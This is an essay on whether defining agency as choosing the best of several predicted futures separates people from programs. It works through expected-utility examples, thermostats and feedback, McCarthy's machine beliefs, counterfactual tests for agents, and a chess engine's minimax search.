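# Agency as Choosing the Best of Several Possible Futures, and Whether This Separates People from Computer Programs

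## The definition and what it is asked to do

In the most general sense, an agent is something that acts, such as a person crossing a road but not a stone rolling across it. Under the selection definition, which recurs in philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent predicts what would follow from each action open to it, ranks these futures by some criterion, and takes the action that leads to the best one.

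The definition seems, at least at first, to describe well how people make up their minds, but it could also serve as a specification for a computer program. A person who weighs two job offers seems to fit it, and so does car software that compares two routes. If both do fit, choosing among predicted futures cannot be what separates people from programs, and anyone who thinks something does separate them must amend the definition or look for the difference elsewhere. The question also bears on how people ordinarily talk about AI systems, since those who say that a system "has a goal" often mean that it picks its actions for where they lead.

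### The rule, and a walk to campus

To turn the definition into a rule, start with a list of options, the actions that a system treats as available before it chooses. For each option $a$, list the outcomes $o$ that might follow, the probability $P(o \mid a)$ of each, and a number $U(o,a)$, its utility, for how good it would be. The expected utility of the option is then

$$E(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o,a)$$

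and the rule is to take the option with the highest $E(a)$.

The fullest recent statement comes from a paper about physics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three necessary conditions on an agent:

1. It can build a world model, an internal representation of the world outside it that includes its own place there.
2. It can use this model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions.
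3. It can reliably perform the action that maximises expected utility.

To meet the second condition, the agent makes a copy of its world model for each option, models itself taking that option in that copy, and predicts what might happen. It ranks these possible futures using its utilities.

Adlam and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The walker gets exercise, worth +5, but may get wet, which is worth −10. A walk in the rain is therefore worth −5 and a dry walk +5. With a 0.8 chance of rain, walking scores (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. Adlam and colleagues give no number for the bus, so the bus figures here are invented to complete the comparison. They assume that the bus is late three times in ten, that arriving late is worth −4 and a punctual ride is worth 0, and that a walker always arrives on time. The bus then scores (0.3 × −4)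 + (0.7 × 0) = −1.2, so under the rule the person takes the bus.

A person can follow that calculation with a pencil. Five lines of Python, a common programming language, follow it as well:

```
futures = {
    "walk": [(0.8, -5), (0.2, 5)],
    "bus": [(0.3, -4), (0.7, 0)],
}
print(max(futures, key=lambda a: sum(p * u for p, u in futures[a])))
```

The program prints "bus", which counts as selecting under the formula alone. It does not meet all three conditions, because it builds no world model (somebody typed in the eight numbers) and does not board the bus. A programmer could fix the first problem with a live weather forecast and the bus company's tracking data, and the second with a wheeled robot. The resulting system would be clumsy, but its probability of rain would come from the world and its choice would have an effect there. Most of the difficulty in meeting the definition evidently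 lies in building the model rather than in doing the arithmetic.

People seldom calculate expected utility when making everyday decisions, as Adlam and colleagues acknowledge. They call the formula an unrealistic idealisation, cite abundant evidence that real agents sometimes fail to maximise expected utility, and claim only that the model captures the approximate form of many important decisions. Their third condition therefore requires an agent to be able to do the best-ranked thing reliably, but allows for occasional failures. Without that allowance, a program that calculates expected utility would meet the definition more easily than a person would.

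### Versions of the same idea

The selection definition has no single author, and its versions serve different purposes. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, offers it as advice. Mullen (2018), in a philosophy thesis, summarises the theory as holding that an agent ought to choose an option that is best in light of the agent's beliefs and desires. Mullen argues that an agent's options are, in a typical case, the decisions the agent is certain they can make. On that view, the commuter's options are *deciding* to walk and *deciding* to take the bus, because the commuter can't be certain that the bus will come. This advice presupposes an agent, and it becomes a definition of agency only when someone turns it into a description of what agents do.

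Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, separate what an agent is from what it should do. They count as an agent anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. An ideal *rational* agent is a much narrower category. For every possible history of what it has perceived, it does whatever is expected to maximise a performance measure, given that history and its built-in knowledge. An outside observer chooses this measure, such as the amount of dirt a cleaning robot removes in an eight-hour shift, and the robot need not contain any representation of it. In such a machine, the designer may have done all the comparing of futures.

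Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have focused on the word "could". In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes the brain as running an instinctive planning algorithm that keeps track of which states it knows a path to. He calls these states "reachable". Actions are labelled reachable from the start, and other states get the label by following from actions. Yudkowsky proposes that, from the inside, this labelling feels like being able to do the thing. Contributors to the forum have built the rest of the definition in the same vocabulary, using "would" for the predicted result of an option and "should" for the option whose result ranks highest. A programmer can therefore apply the procedure to any list of options and payoffs, even a silly one, and it will still correctly select the highest-ranked option.

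The standard theory in the philosophy of action requires less than the selection definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an intentional action as one caused in the right way by the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. One desire and one belief are enough, so somebody who wants coffee, believes there is some in the kitchen and therefore goes there has acted, even if they never thought of tea. The selection definition also requires a comparison between alternatives, so anyone who uses it has to explain where that comparison happens.

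### Three readings

In the commuter example, walking scores 5 − 10*p* when the chance of rain is *p*. With the invented figures for the bus, walking is better whenever *p* is below 0.62. A gadget by the front door could store only this threshold and light up a picture of a bus when the forecast exceeds 62 per cent. Every morning, its output would match the choice of somebody who works through both futures.

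The gadget behaves *as if* it chose, and on one reading of the definition that is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, which it traces to Daniel Dennett, that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs, desires and agency to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour successfully. Russell and Norvig lean the same way with their phrase "can be viewed as". The problem is that this reading covers too many things. Physicists can derive a planet's path by treating it as the one path, among all those between two points, for which a quantity called the action is stationary (often a minimum), so a planet also moves as if it had compared orbits. A defender can correctly answer that describing the planet as choosing adds nothing to what an astronomer could already predict, but this answer makes agency depend partly on what else the observer knows.

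On the process reading, a system is an agent only if something inside it compares predicted futures. This reading fits the wording of the definition best, since a prediction is something a system has to contain. It also matches the realism that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most proponents of the standard theory presume, on which it is right to ascribe mental states only if the internal states are there, with the right contents. The commuter who thinks it over passes this test, and the gadget fails. The two can also behave differently. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a late bus to 0.9. The bus now scores −3.6 against −3 for walking under the same 0.8 chance of rain, so the person who compares futures walks while the gadget still shows a bus. Behaviour can therefore be evidence of process, provided that somebody varies the right condition.

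It is less obvious how to apply the process reading to a trained neural network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that searches explicitly through possible continuations with a network that proposes a move at once, and describes the network as relying on learned behaviours that perform "a form of implicit planning". This description does not establish whether any process inside the network compares futures.

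"Does what leads to the best" can also be read literally, to mean that the action must actually be the best one. If the forecast of 0.8 was a misprint for 0.2, walking was worth +3, and the commuter on the bus missed the optimum despite reasoning well. Russell and Norvig reject this as a standard for rationality, using the example of a pedestrian on the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend, checks that there is no traffic, steps into the road, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. The pedestrian was rational, since crossing an empty road usually succeeds and there was no way to foresee the door. An agent that could detect falling doors would have fared better without being more rational. Bengio and colleagues relax the requirement in a different way, arguing that in practice an agent does not need the best plan because several will be good enough.

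If the true-optimum reading separates people from programs at all, it probably counts more programs than people as agents. A program can check every possible game of noughts and crosses and always choose the best move, but neither people nor programs can do the same for a career or a marriage.

### A ladder of agents

Russell and Norvig also supply a scale on which to place particular systems. Adlam and colleagues set it out from the textbook's 2003 edition, with these examples:

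| Kind of agent | What settles the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Fixed rules applied to what it senses now | A thermostat; a robot vacuum that turns when it meets an obstacle |
| Model-based reflex | Fixed rules plus a simple internal model | A robot vacuum that keeps track of where it has been |
| Goal-based | A test of whether possible actions would achieve an aim | A robot taxi that compares routes until one reaches the destination in time |
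| Utility-based | A score for each possible outcome | A robot taxi that trades off time, cost and comfort and takes the best route overall |

There is a fifth kind, the learning agent, which Adlam and colleagues leave aside.

A system can have a model and still not select among possible actions. The vacuum that remembers where it has been uses its record to trigger a fixed rule, and does not predict what would happen if it turned left instead of right. The goal-based taxi is the first to predict the results of alternative actions. The utility-based taxi adds a finer criterion for judging them, and Adlam and colleagues name this kind as the closest to their own conception. This addition is smaller than it looks, because a goal is already a criterion with two scores, "arrives in time" and "does not". The larger change is from following rules to evaluating possible actions.

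Russell and Norvig apply the word "agent" to everything in the table. Adlam and colleagues do not dispute that classification, but they consider a thermostat "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense, and they reserve their own conditions for systems that deliberate. Any disagreement about whether a thermostat is an agent is therefore partly about where on the ladder the word should begin to apply.

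The ladder sorts mechanisms. Every example in the table is a machine, but a person could fit in any row. Blinking at a puff of air is a reflex, and planning a holiday within a budget takes much more than that.

### What a dividing line would take

A definition of agency separates people from programs only if it contains a condition that people meet and no program could meet. "Program" here has to mean a running program together with its sensors, memory and means of acting. Russell and Norvig express this combination as agent = architecture + program. Without the architecture, the comparison is trivial, because code that isn't running on anything can't act.

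The word "could" makes the claim strong. A single program that meets the condition refutes it, even if that program is useless for anything else, but a thousand failed programs would not be enough to establish it, because somebody may write a better one. When Russell and Norvig used an automated taxi driver as their worked example in 1995, they said such a system was still somewhat out of reach. Driving a taxi through a city then separated people from every existing program. It no longer does, because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Differences between people and today's programs can matter a great deal to an employer or a regulator, but they reflect the state of engineering at a certain date.

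The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has proposed a condition that, if he is right, people meet and programs never will. As Adlam and colleagues relate, he argued in 1994 from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that conscious understanding must depend on brain processes that are non-computable, meaning that no program could carry them out. Connecting this condition with agency would take a further argument. Adlam and colleagues point out that the theory of consciousness Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff gives no explicit account of deliberation. Choosing between walking and taking the bus also does not appear to require anything non-computable.

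A more ordinary objection concerns the utilities. Adlam and colleagues assume that their agent has values or desires, which the utilities measure. The −5 in the five-line program is there because somebody typed it, and it doesn't measure any desire of the program's. So a critic may accept every step of the calculation and still say that the program is not an agent, because it wants nothing. This doesn't contradict the three conditions, which are presented only as necessary. The objection is serious, but it makes desire, rather than selection among futures, the difference between people and programs. The critic then needs an account of desire that includes people and excludes every possible program. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how hard that is. Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their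 own desires, as when someone wants to be moved by kindness and not by spite. Such desires have the structure of a ranking of criteria, and a program that can rank routes can also rank criteria. Frankfurt's condition therefore excludes programs only if they could have no desires to begin with.

The claim that people choose the best of several possible futures also needs evidence. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kulakova and colleagues, in which participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions that led to distinct outcomes. This fits the definition of agency as selection, but it is evidence about how acting feels, and only indirectly about whether participants acted as they did because they compared futures.

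The difference between people and programs could also be one of degree. Bengio and colleagues hold that agency comes in degrees, which depend on a system's goal-directedness, its intelligence and the range of actions open to it. Adlam and colleagues also accept degrees of agency, at least for non-quantum systems. A program might then have far less agency than a person without failing any condition outright.

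A definition of agency can be sound without separating people from programs. Alfred Mele has defended the standard theory of action on this ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his reply, the theory is meant to explain what it is to perform an intentional action, not to identify the capacity that separates human from non-human agency, so it shouldn't be rejected for failing to do so. Adlam and colleagues deliberately keep their three conditions modest so that they apply to natural and artificial agents alike, but they conclude that no purely quantum system can be an agent. To compare two options, a system must run the same world model forward twice, which requires two copies, and the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids copying an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Their conclusion also rests on a further argument about the selection step. Ordinary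 computers copy data easily, so they don't face the copying problem.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, defines agency even more broadly. In his Promise Theory, a framework for systems whose parts cooperate without central command, agents may be atoms, cells, people or software. Agency means only that no outside influence can fully determine what a thing does, and he warns against confusing it with free will. The definition deliberately does not distinguish a person from a database server, because Burgess wants to describe both in the same terms. The selection definition is much narrower. On the process reading, it excludes atoms and the gadget by the door, but whether it excludes a thermostat depends on what happens between the thermometer and the switch.

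## Control without foresight in a thermostat

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, the set point, by turning a heater on and off. The simplest kind has two positions and a switching margin, which stops the heater from flicking on and off whenever the temperature crosses the set point. With a set point of 20°C and a margin of one degree either way, the whole device comes down to one rule. If $T$ is the temperature it measures now and $h$ is the present state of the heater, the next state is

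$$h'=\begin{cases}\text{on} & \text{if } T\le 19\\ \text{off} & \text{if } T\ge 21\\ h & \text{if } 19<T<21\end{cases}$$

Suppose the heater warms the room by 0.1°C a minute and the room loses 0.05°C a minute when the heater is off. The room starts at 18°C, so the heater comes on. Ten minutes later the room passes 19°C, but the heater stays on because the thermostat doesn't switch it between the thresholds. After half an hour the room reaches 21°C and the heater goes off. The room then takes 40 minutes to cool to 19°C, the heater takes 20 minutes to warm it again, and the cycle repeats. If somebody opens a window and the room loses heat twice as fast, the heater runs for 40 minutes in every hour instead of 20, and the room still stays between 19°C and 21°C.

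The thermostat reaches a target temperature and holds it against a disturbance while storing only two thresholds and one fact about the past, whether the heater was already on. It compares only the present temperature with a threshold. It does not represent what the temperature will be in ten minutes, so it cannot compare the result of having the heater on with the result of having it off.

A device that contained both would be easy to build. At 20°C, using the rates above, it would predict 21°C in ten minutes with the heater on and 19.5°C with it off, score each by its distance from 20°C, and turn the heater off. An ordinary thermostat would leave the heater on if it was already running at 20°C. The forecasting thermostat meets the selection definition on the process reading, though in a very simple form.

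### Purpose as feedback

An ordinary thermostat has no foresight, but there is an old case for saying that it has a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tied purpose to negative feedback, in which a system uses the difference between its present state and its goal to reduce that difference. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but the essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field studying complex systems.

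In the essay, Rosenblueth and his co-authors deliberately ignore what is inside a system and look only at what goes in and what comes out. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admit that this is vague and clarify it with examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition. A gun serves its owner's purpose, but the owner can just as well fire it at random. They call machines such as a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo works. They never mention thermostats, but their description of the torpedo also fits a thermostat if one replaces the distance from the ship with the difference between the room's temperature and the set point.

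"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the system itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thermostat supplies none of the heat and only controls the heater's energy, which would make its behaviour passive. The system with the purpose therefore has to be the thermostat and the heater together.

Rosenblueth and colleagues treat prediction as a refinement of purpose, not a requirement for it. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting where that source will go, and a thermostat also acts without predicting. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, but as they describe it, the cat predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. Neither case has to involve working out what would follow from each of several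 actions, so a system can rank quite high on their scale of predictive behaviour without ever comparing options.

They also thought that the same analysis covers machines and living things, and reported finding no qualitative difference between them so far. Their most striking evidence is that both can fail in a similar way. A machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots may correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way, and swing wider each time until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do something similar when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, and the water spills. This is decent evidence that feedback guides the arm, but much weaker evidence about how the person came to want a drink. According to the essay, people select the purpose of a voluntary action, and the movement then follows automatically.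 A thermostat also acts automatically, but somebody else selects its purpose by setting the dial.

A defender of the feedback account can reply that feedback also sets the goals. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. One loop could then supply the set point of another. For example, falling blood sugar might send somebody to the kitchen. This may explain a good deal of behaviour, but it does not obviously explain how a commuter considers both taking the bus and walking, unless one of the loops contains a forecast of each.

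### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ascribed beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK.

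McCarthy concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says that he insists on them partly as a provocation. But he claims they have a modest benefit, because they describe what thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms have in common. When the upstairs of his own house was too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, but both hypotheses were sensible ones to check, and he could state them without knowing how either device worked inside. He thinks complexity has little to do with whether beliefs can usefully be ascribed to a machine, since a car is more complex than a thermostat and yet it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to it.

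The philosopher John Searle found it funny that McCarthy said a thermostat can have beliefs. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he calls this his all-time favourite exaggerated claim for the digital computer and says he admires McCarthy's courage. The claim is funny if belief requires more than McCarthy's test does, such as understanding what "too cold" means. McCarthy explicitly does not attribute that understanding to the thermostat, so he and Searle disagree more about the word "belief" than about the device.

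Who is right matters little for the selection definition, because all three beliefs are about the present. McCarthy says the thermostat has no opinion even about whether the heat is on. It therefore has no beliefs about what turning the heat on would do or whether it could do something else, so even the most generous account of its mental states includes no predicted futures or options.

### One run at the world

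*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) provides terms for what is missing. A *selection* process, typically an algorithm that tunes a neural network by repeated trials, can produce a candidate, evaluate it, and try another, and only its final output matters. A *control* process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, has only one run, so every move matters and it can't go back to see how a different move would have turned out.

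A controller's performance is harder to judge than a selection process's. With a selection process, one can list the candidates and compare the winner with a random pick. A thermostat produces only one history of the room's temperature and contains no others, so anyone who says it hit a small target among many possible histories has to supply the other histories.

Demski places several things along this line. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no means of acting, so it does its job without controlling anything. A thermostat corrects whatever its sensors register as off target. Actual thermostats represent the target explicitly, but one can imagine a similar device in which no single part does. He sees plants as very complex thermostats of this second kind. They have no apparent explicit target, yet they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, and he is willing to call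 them relatively agentic.

Demski's most useful example here is the guided missile. A missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target, and may reason about how to reach it, but it probably gets its course from a formula without trying out alternatives. (Demski says he isn't sure whether this is true of actual missiles.) If that is right, adding foresight to a thermostat would not be enough to satisfy the process reading. The thermostat would also have to forecast the results of more than one action, which amounts to putting a selection process inside a controller.

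Demski thinks that things start to look like agents somewhere before that stage, and he doesn't claim to have found the single correct dividing line. He considers several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and finds counterexamples. By the end he suspects that the two may be ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. The doubt is fair, but it gives little reason to think that the thermostat itself selects. One can analyse its rule as the result of somebody's selection among rules, but that selection happened at the factory.

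### Crossing the wires

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that doesn't require looking inside the system. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects. On this view, an agent does things for reasons, so its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop water as well as any plug, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

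In the worked example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. After enough trials to detect either change, a mouse that wants the cheese should switch to choosing left.

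As a further check, to rule out coincidence, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice have no effect on anything and then moves the cheese again. If the mouse's rule no longer responds to the cheese, it had been responding because of what the choice would bring about. Kenton and his co-authors prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to every change. Real mice don't, so the proof covers an ideal case.

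If a thermostat's wires are crossed so that its "heat" signal runs a cooler, the room gets colder when the thermostat calls for heat at 19°C. It keeps calling for heat as the temperature falls to 18°C and then 17°C. The feedback now increases the error, and nothing in the thermostat's rule can detect this. A person who turned a dial to "warm" and got cold air would soon try turning it the other way. Kenton and colleagues consider almost the same case, a heater altered so that it cools, and conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

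They add, however, that the designers would probably have designed the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* therefore does adapt, and counts as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't once it is frozen after training.

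If we include the designers, the larger system counts as an agent, but this doesn't make the thermostat one. The designers do the adapting, by thinking about what a different circuit would do. If the wires get crossed after the designers have retired, the thermostat goes on cooling the room. Similarly, if a plumber chose a rock to fit a pipe, and would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, then the rock and the plumber together are an agent, but nobody would conclude that the rock is one. Including the designers does explain why it feels natural to speak of the thermostat's goal. As Kenton and his co-authors put it, simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

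A slightly better thermostat shows another difference between their test and the selection definition. It has a second rule, acting as a controller on top of the first, that reverses the meaning of the two signals if the room has moved away from the set point for ten minutes while the thermostat was trying to correct it. This thermostat recovers from crossed wires, so it adapts to that particular change, yet it still predicts nothing and compares no options. The forecasting thermostat does compare two futures, but if, according to its stored figures, the "heat" signal warms the room, it will make the same mistake as the ordinary one when the wires are crossed. Correcting one stored figure would fix this, whereas the ordinary thermostat has no such figure and needs a new rule.

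Adaptation of this sort comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, later ranked a human as more agentic than a fish and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat. Following Daniel Dennett, they divide agents into those that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. The thermostat that reverses its signals adapts by experience, but only to a single fact. Only planning clearly involves the comparison that the selection definition describes.

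The ordinary thermostat is an agent on the as-if reading, because somebody who says that it is trying to keep the room at 20°C will correctly predict what it does when a window opens. This works only while the wiring is right. If the wires are crossed, the thermostat keeps chilling a cold room, and anyone predicting from its supposed goal will wrongly expect it to stop. On the process reading, it is not an agent however it is wired, because it compares no futures. But this does not separate people from programs, since the forecasting thermostat does compare futures and would take only a few lines of code.

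## A chess engine choosing a move

The forecasting thermostat compares two futures, each a single temperature. A chess engine compares far more, and in each one an opponent who is trying to win makes half the moves. People who argue about whether machines can choose have often used chess engines as their example, partly because anyone who reads the code can see how the engine gets from a position to a move.

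The engine starts from the position, meaning where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, and lists every legal move. It tries each move on a board in its memory, then each of the opponent's legal replies, and so on to a set depth. It then scores the positions it reaches. A crude scoring function counts only material. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the score is the engine's total minus the opponent's.

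These scores belong to positions several moves away, so the engine has to carry them back to the moves it can make now. The usual rule for this is minimax, which assumes that the opponent always picks the reply with the lowest score and that the engine always picks the move with the highest. Write $e(s)$ for the score of a position $s$, and $Result(a,s)$ for the position that move $a$ produces. The value of a position is then

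$$V(s)=\begin{cases}e(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is at the depth limit}\\ \max_a V(Result(a,s)) & \text{if the engine is to move}\\ \min_a V(Result(a,s)) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the engine has only two legal moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead:

```
A -- the opponent's replies lead to 3 or 5
B -- the opponent's replies lead to 2 or 9
```

The opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to 3, and B with the reply that leads to 2. A is therefore worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the engine plays A. The 9 is the best outcome in the tree, but the engine would get it only if the opponent blundered.

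The engine can reach the same decision without looking at the 9. Once it knows that A is worth 3, it looks at the first reply to B and finds a 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less, whatever the other reply is worth, so B can't beat A and the engine drops it. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. How much it saves depends on the order in which the engine checks the replies. If it had found the 9 first, it would have had to check the 2 as well. With 35 legal moves in every position, which is typical for the middle of a game, and a depth of four moves (two by each side), plain minimax has to score about 1.5 million final positions. Alpha-beta has to score only 2,449 if it happens to try the best move first in every position.

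### Within the limits of the search

On the process reading, the engine meets the selection definition. It has a world model, made up of the board and the rules. It predicts a future for each option, ranks the futures by a criterion, and plays the top-ranked move. It also fits the three conditions of Adlam, McQueen and Waegell fairly well. One side in its model is its own, and trying out each candidate move on a board in memory serves the same purpose as their separate copies of the world model. The definition sets no minimum size for the world, so a board of sixty-four squares is enough.

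Because of pruning, the engine computes only an upper bound of 2 for B, not its exact value, so it does not fully rank the possible futures. But to pick the best option, it only needs to establish that the others are no better. People use the same shortcut. Someone who learns that a flat costs twice their budget usually rules it out without viewing it.

Minimax is also a special case of the expected-utility rule, in which the engine gives probability 1 to the opponent's strongest reply. Suppose instead that a weaker opponent picks the wrong reply with probability $q$. A is then worth $3+2q$ and B is worth $2+7q$, so the trap, B, is the better move whenever $q$ is above 0.2. Whether the engine chooses well therefore depends on whether its model of the opponent is right, just as the commuter's choice depended on the forecast.

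Search depth matters at least as much. An engine that counts material and looks only at its own next move will take a defended pawn with its queen, because it calculates a gain of 1. If it looks one reply further, it finds that the opponent can take the queen, for a net loss of 8. A search that stops before the end of the game could always miss something just beyond it, so the engine does what leads to the best outcome only as far as it has searched. On the true-optimum reading, it qualifies only in positions where it can search to the end of the game. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, makes a more general version of this point. He says that an agent computes the result of an action as an item in some simplified space of approximate situations, rather than as a full state of the world, and he thinks that part of the problem of building human-level AI is inventing the right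 space.

An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), describes the usual chess program in much the same way as above. The program goes down the list of moves, scores each one, and plays the one with the highest score or perhaps the first that is good enough. Because the program considers alternatives, McCarthy ascribes a little free will to it, but none to a car.

McCarthy also lists ways in which people choose differently. A human player compares the consequences of two moves in detail, while the program compares only two numbers. A human player can also think about the set of available moves as a whole. Chess players call a position "cramped" when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents even when they see no other advantage in it. McCarthy suspects that a program would need a more elaborate choice structure of this kind to play as well as Deep Blue, the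 IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with a millionth of the computation. But he presents these differences as ideas for better programs, and a scoring function can already include the number of moves each side has.

People and chess engines also differ in how many moves they consider, though this difference is shrinking. An International Master, commenting on the blog post *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), recalls telling the AI researcher David McAllester in the 1980s that he usually considered two or three moves in a position. McAllester, whose reply is the subject of the post, couldn't believe the number was so low. The player adds that engines have since become so fast that they often prune most of the options within milliseconds, which makes them less different from his own thinking than they were.

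### Greedy John

If someone runs the engine twice from the same position, with the same settings and the same contents in memory, it will play A both times. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, gives a precise definition of the property at issue. Let $h$ and $h'$ be any two possible histories of a system, and let $h_t$ be the part of $h$ up to time $t$. The system is deterministic if

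$$h_t=h'_t \;\Rightarrow\; h=h' \quad\text{for every time } t$$

In a deterministic system, two histories that are identical up to some moment stay identical afterwards. This seems to be a problem for the selection definition, which begins with a list of options. If the engine was always going to play A, B seems never to have been an option, and the engine was comparing a possible future with an impossible one. If human brains are deterministic too, the same applies to the commuter who took the bus.

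McCarthy wrote "Simple Deterministic Free Will" to answer this worry. He splits the mechanism that produces an action into two parts. One part works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other decides which consequences are preferable and acts. He states both in the situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use for reasoning about change. In this language, $Result(e,s)$ is the situation that follows if event $e$ happens in situation $s$. A theory that contains only statements of this sort is non-deterministic, because it covers many events that might happen in $s$ and leaves open which of them does. To assert that an event really happens, McCarthy adds

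$$Occurs(e,s)\rightarrow Next(s)=Result(e,s)$$

For an actor with two possible actions, the theory of choice then needs only two more formulas:

$$Occurs(Does(actor,\,Choose(actor,a_1,a_2,s)),\,s)$$

$$Choose(actor,a_1,a_2,s)=\begin{cases}a_1 & \text{if } Prefers(actor,Result(a_1,s),Result(a_2,s))\\ a_2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In McCarthy's example, greedy John prefers any situation in which he is richer. Action $A_1$ would leave him with $2 million and action $A_2$ would leave him with $1 million. These facts describe two possible futures and which one John prefers, but they don't determine which one happens. With the two formulas for choice added, we can conclude that John does $A_1$, so only one future remains.

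John never ends up with $1 million, but the derivation needs that branch. Without the line that gives the result of $A_2$, there is nothing to compare $2 million with, and one can no longer work out what John will do. McCarthy claims that a deterministic mechanism uses a non-deterministic theory as a computing device. The chess engine does the same with A and B. Its move depends on the 2 it found under B, so the calculation has to include B as a possibility, even though the engine will choose A.

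I think this answer works, within limits. The engine's options are the legal moves, and it can compute all of them without first determining which one it will play. The worry depended on the assumption that an option must be a future that the state of the whole world leaves open, and the engine never uses options of that kind.

McCarthy says that readers whose philosophy forbids calling this real free will may call it imitation free will. His account leaves out a good deal, including praise, blame and awareness of having choices. He disagrees with Daniel Dennett, who holds that free will requires complexity, and suggests that greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can be. By that standard, the forecasting thermostat also has free will, but the ordinary thermostat does not. Blinking when something flies at the eye may protect it, but this doesn't involve free will either,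 because the animal doesn't compare consequences. McCarthy contrasts this with an animal that does compare them when deciding whether to push through some bushes where a twig might hit it in the eye.

McCarthy's criterion is internal structure, not behaviour. He therefore excludes a program that reads its moves from a stored table, and he suggests an experiment to find out whether apes compare consequences. He also considers a more general theory in which preferences apply directly to actions instead of to the resulting situations. He doubts that it is needed, because he can't see how to represent an ordinary preference between actions except as a preference between their results. If he is right, the words "predicts what would follow" are a necessary part of the selection definition.

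### "Can, but won't"

It is still not entirely clear what it means to say that the engine *could* have played B. McCarthy had proposed a definition two years earlier, using a system of simple devices that send one another numbers. Under this definition, a device can bring about a result if some sequence of outside signals, replacing the device's own outputs, would bring it about.

In his example, device 2 keeps a running total that begins at 0 and never falls. Device 1 follows a fixed rule and sends it a 2 at the first step, so the total jumps to 2 and is never 1. If somebody disconnected device 1 and sent a 1 in its place, the total would become 1, so device 1 can bring the total to 1 but won't. Device 3 also sends numbers to device 2, but it can't bring the total to 1, because the 2 from device 1 arrives whatever device 3 sends. There is therefore a clear difference between what device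 1 won't do and what device 3 can't do, even though the system is deterministic.

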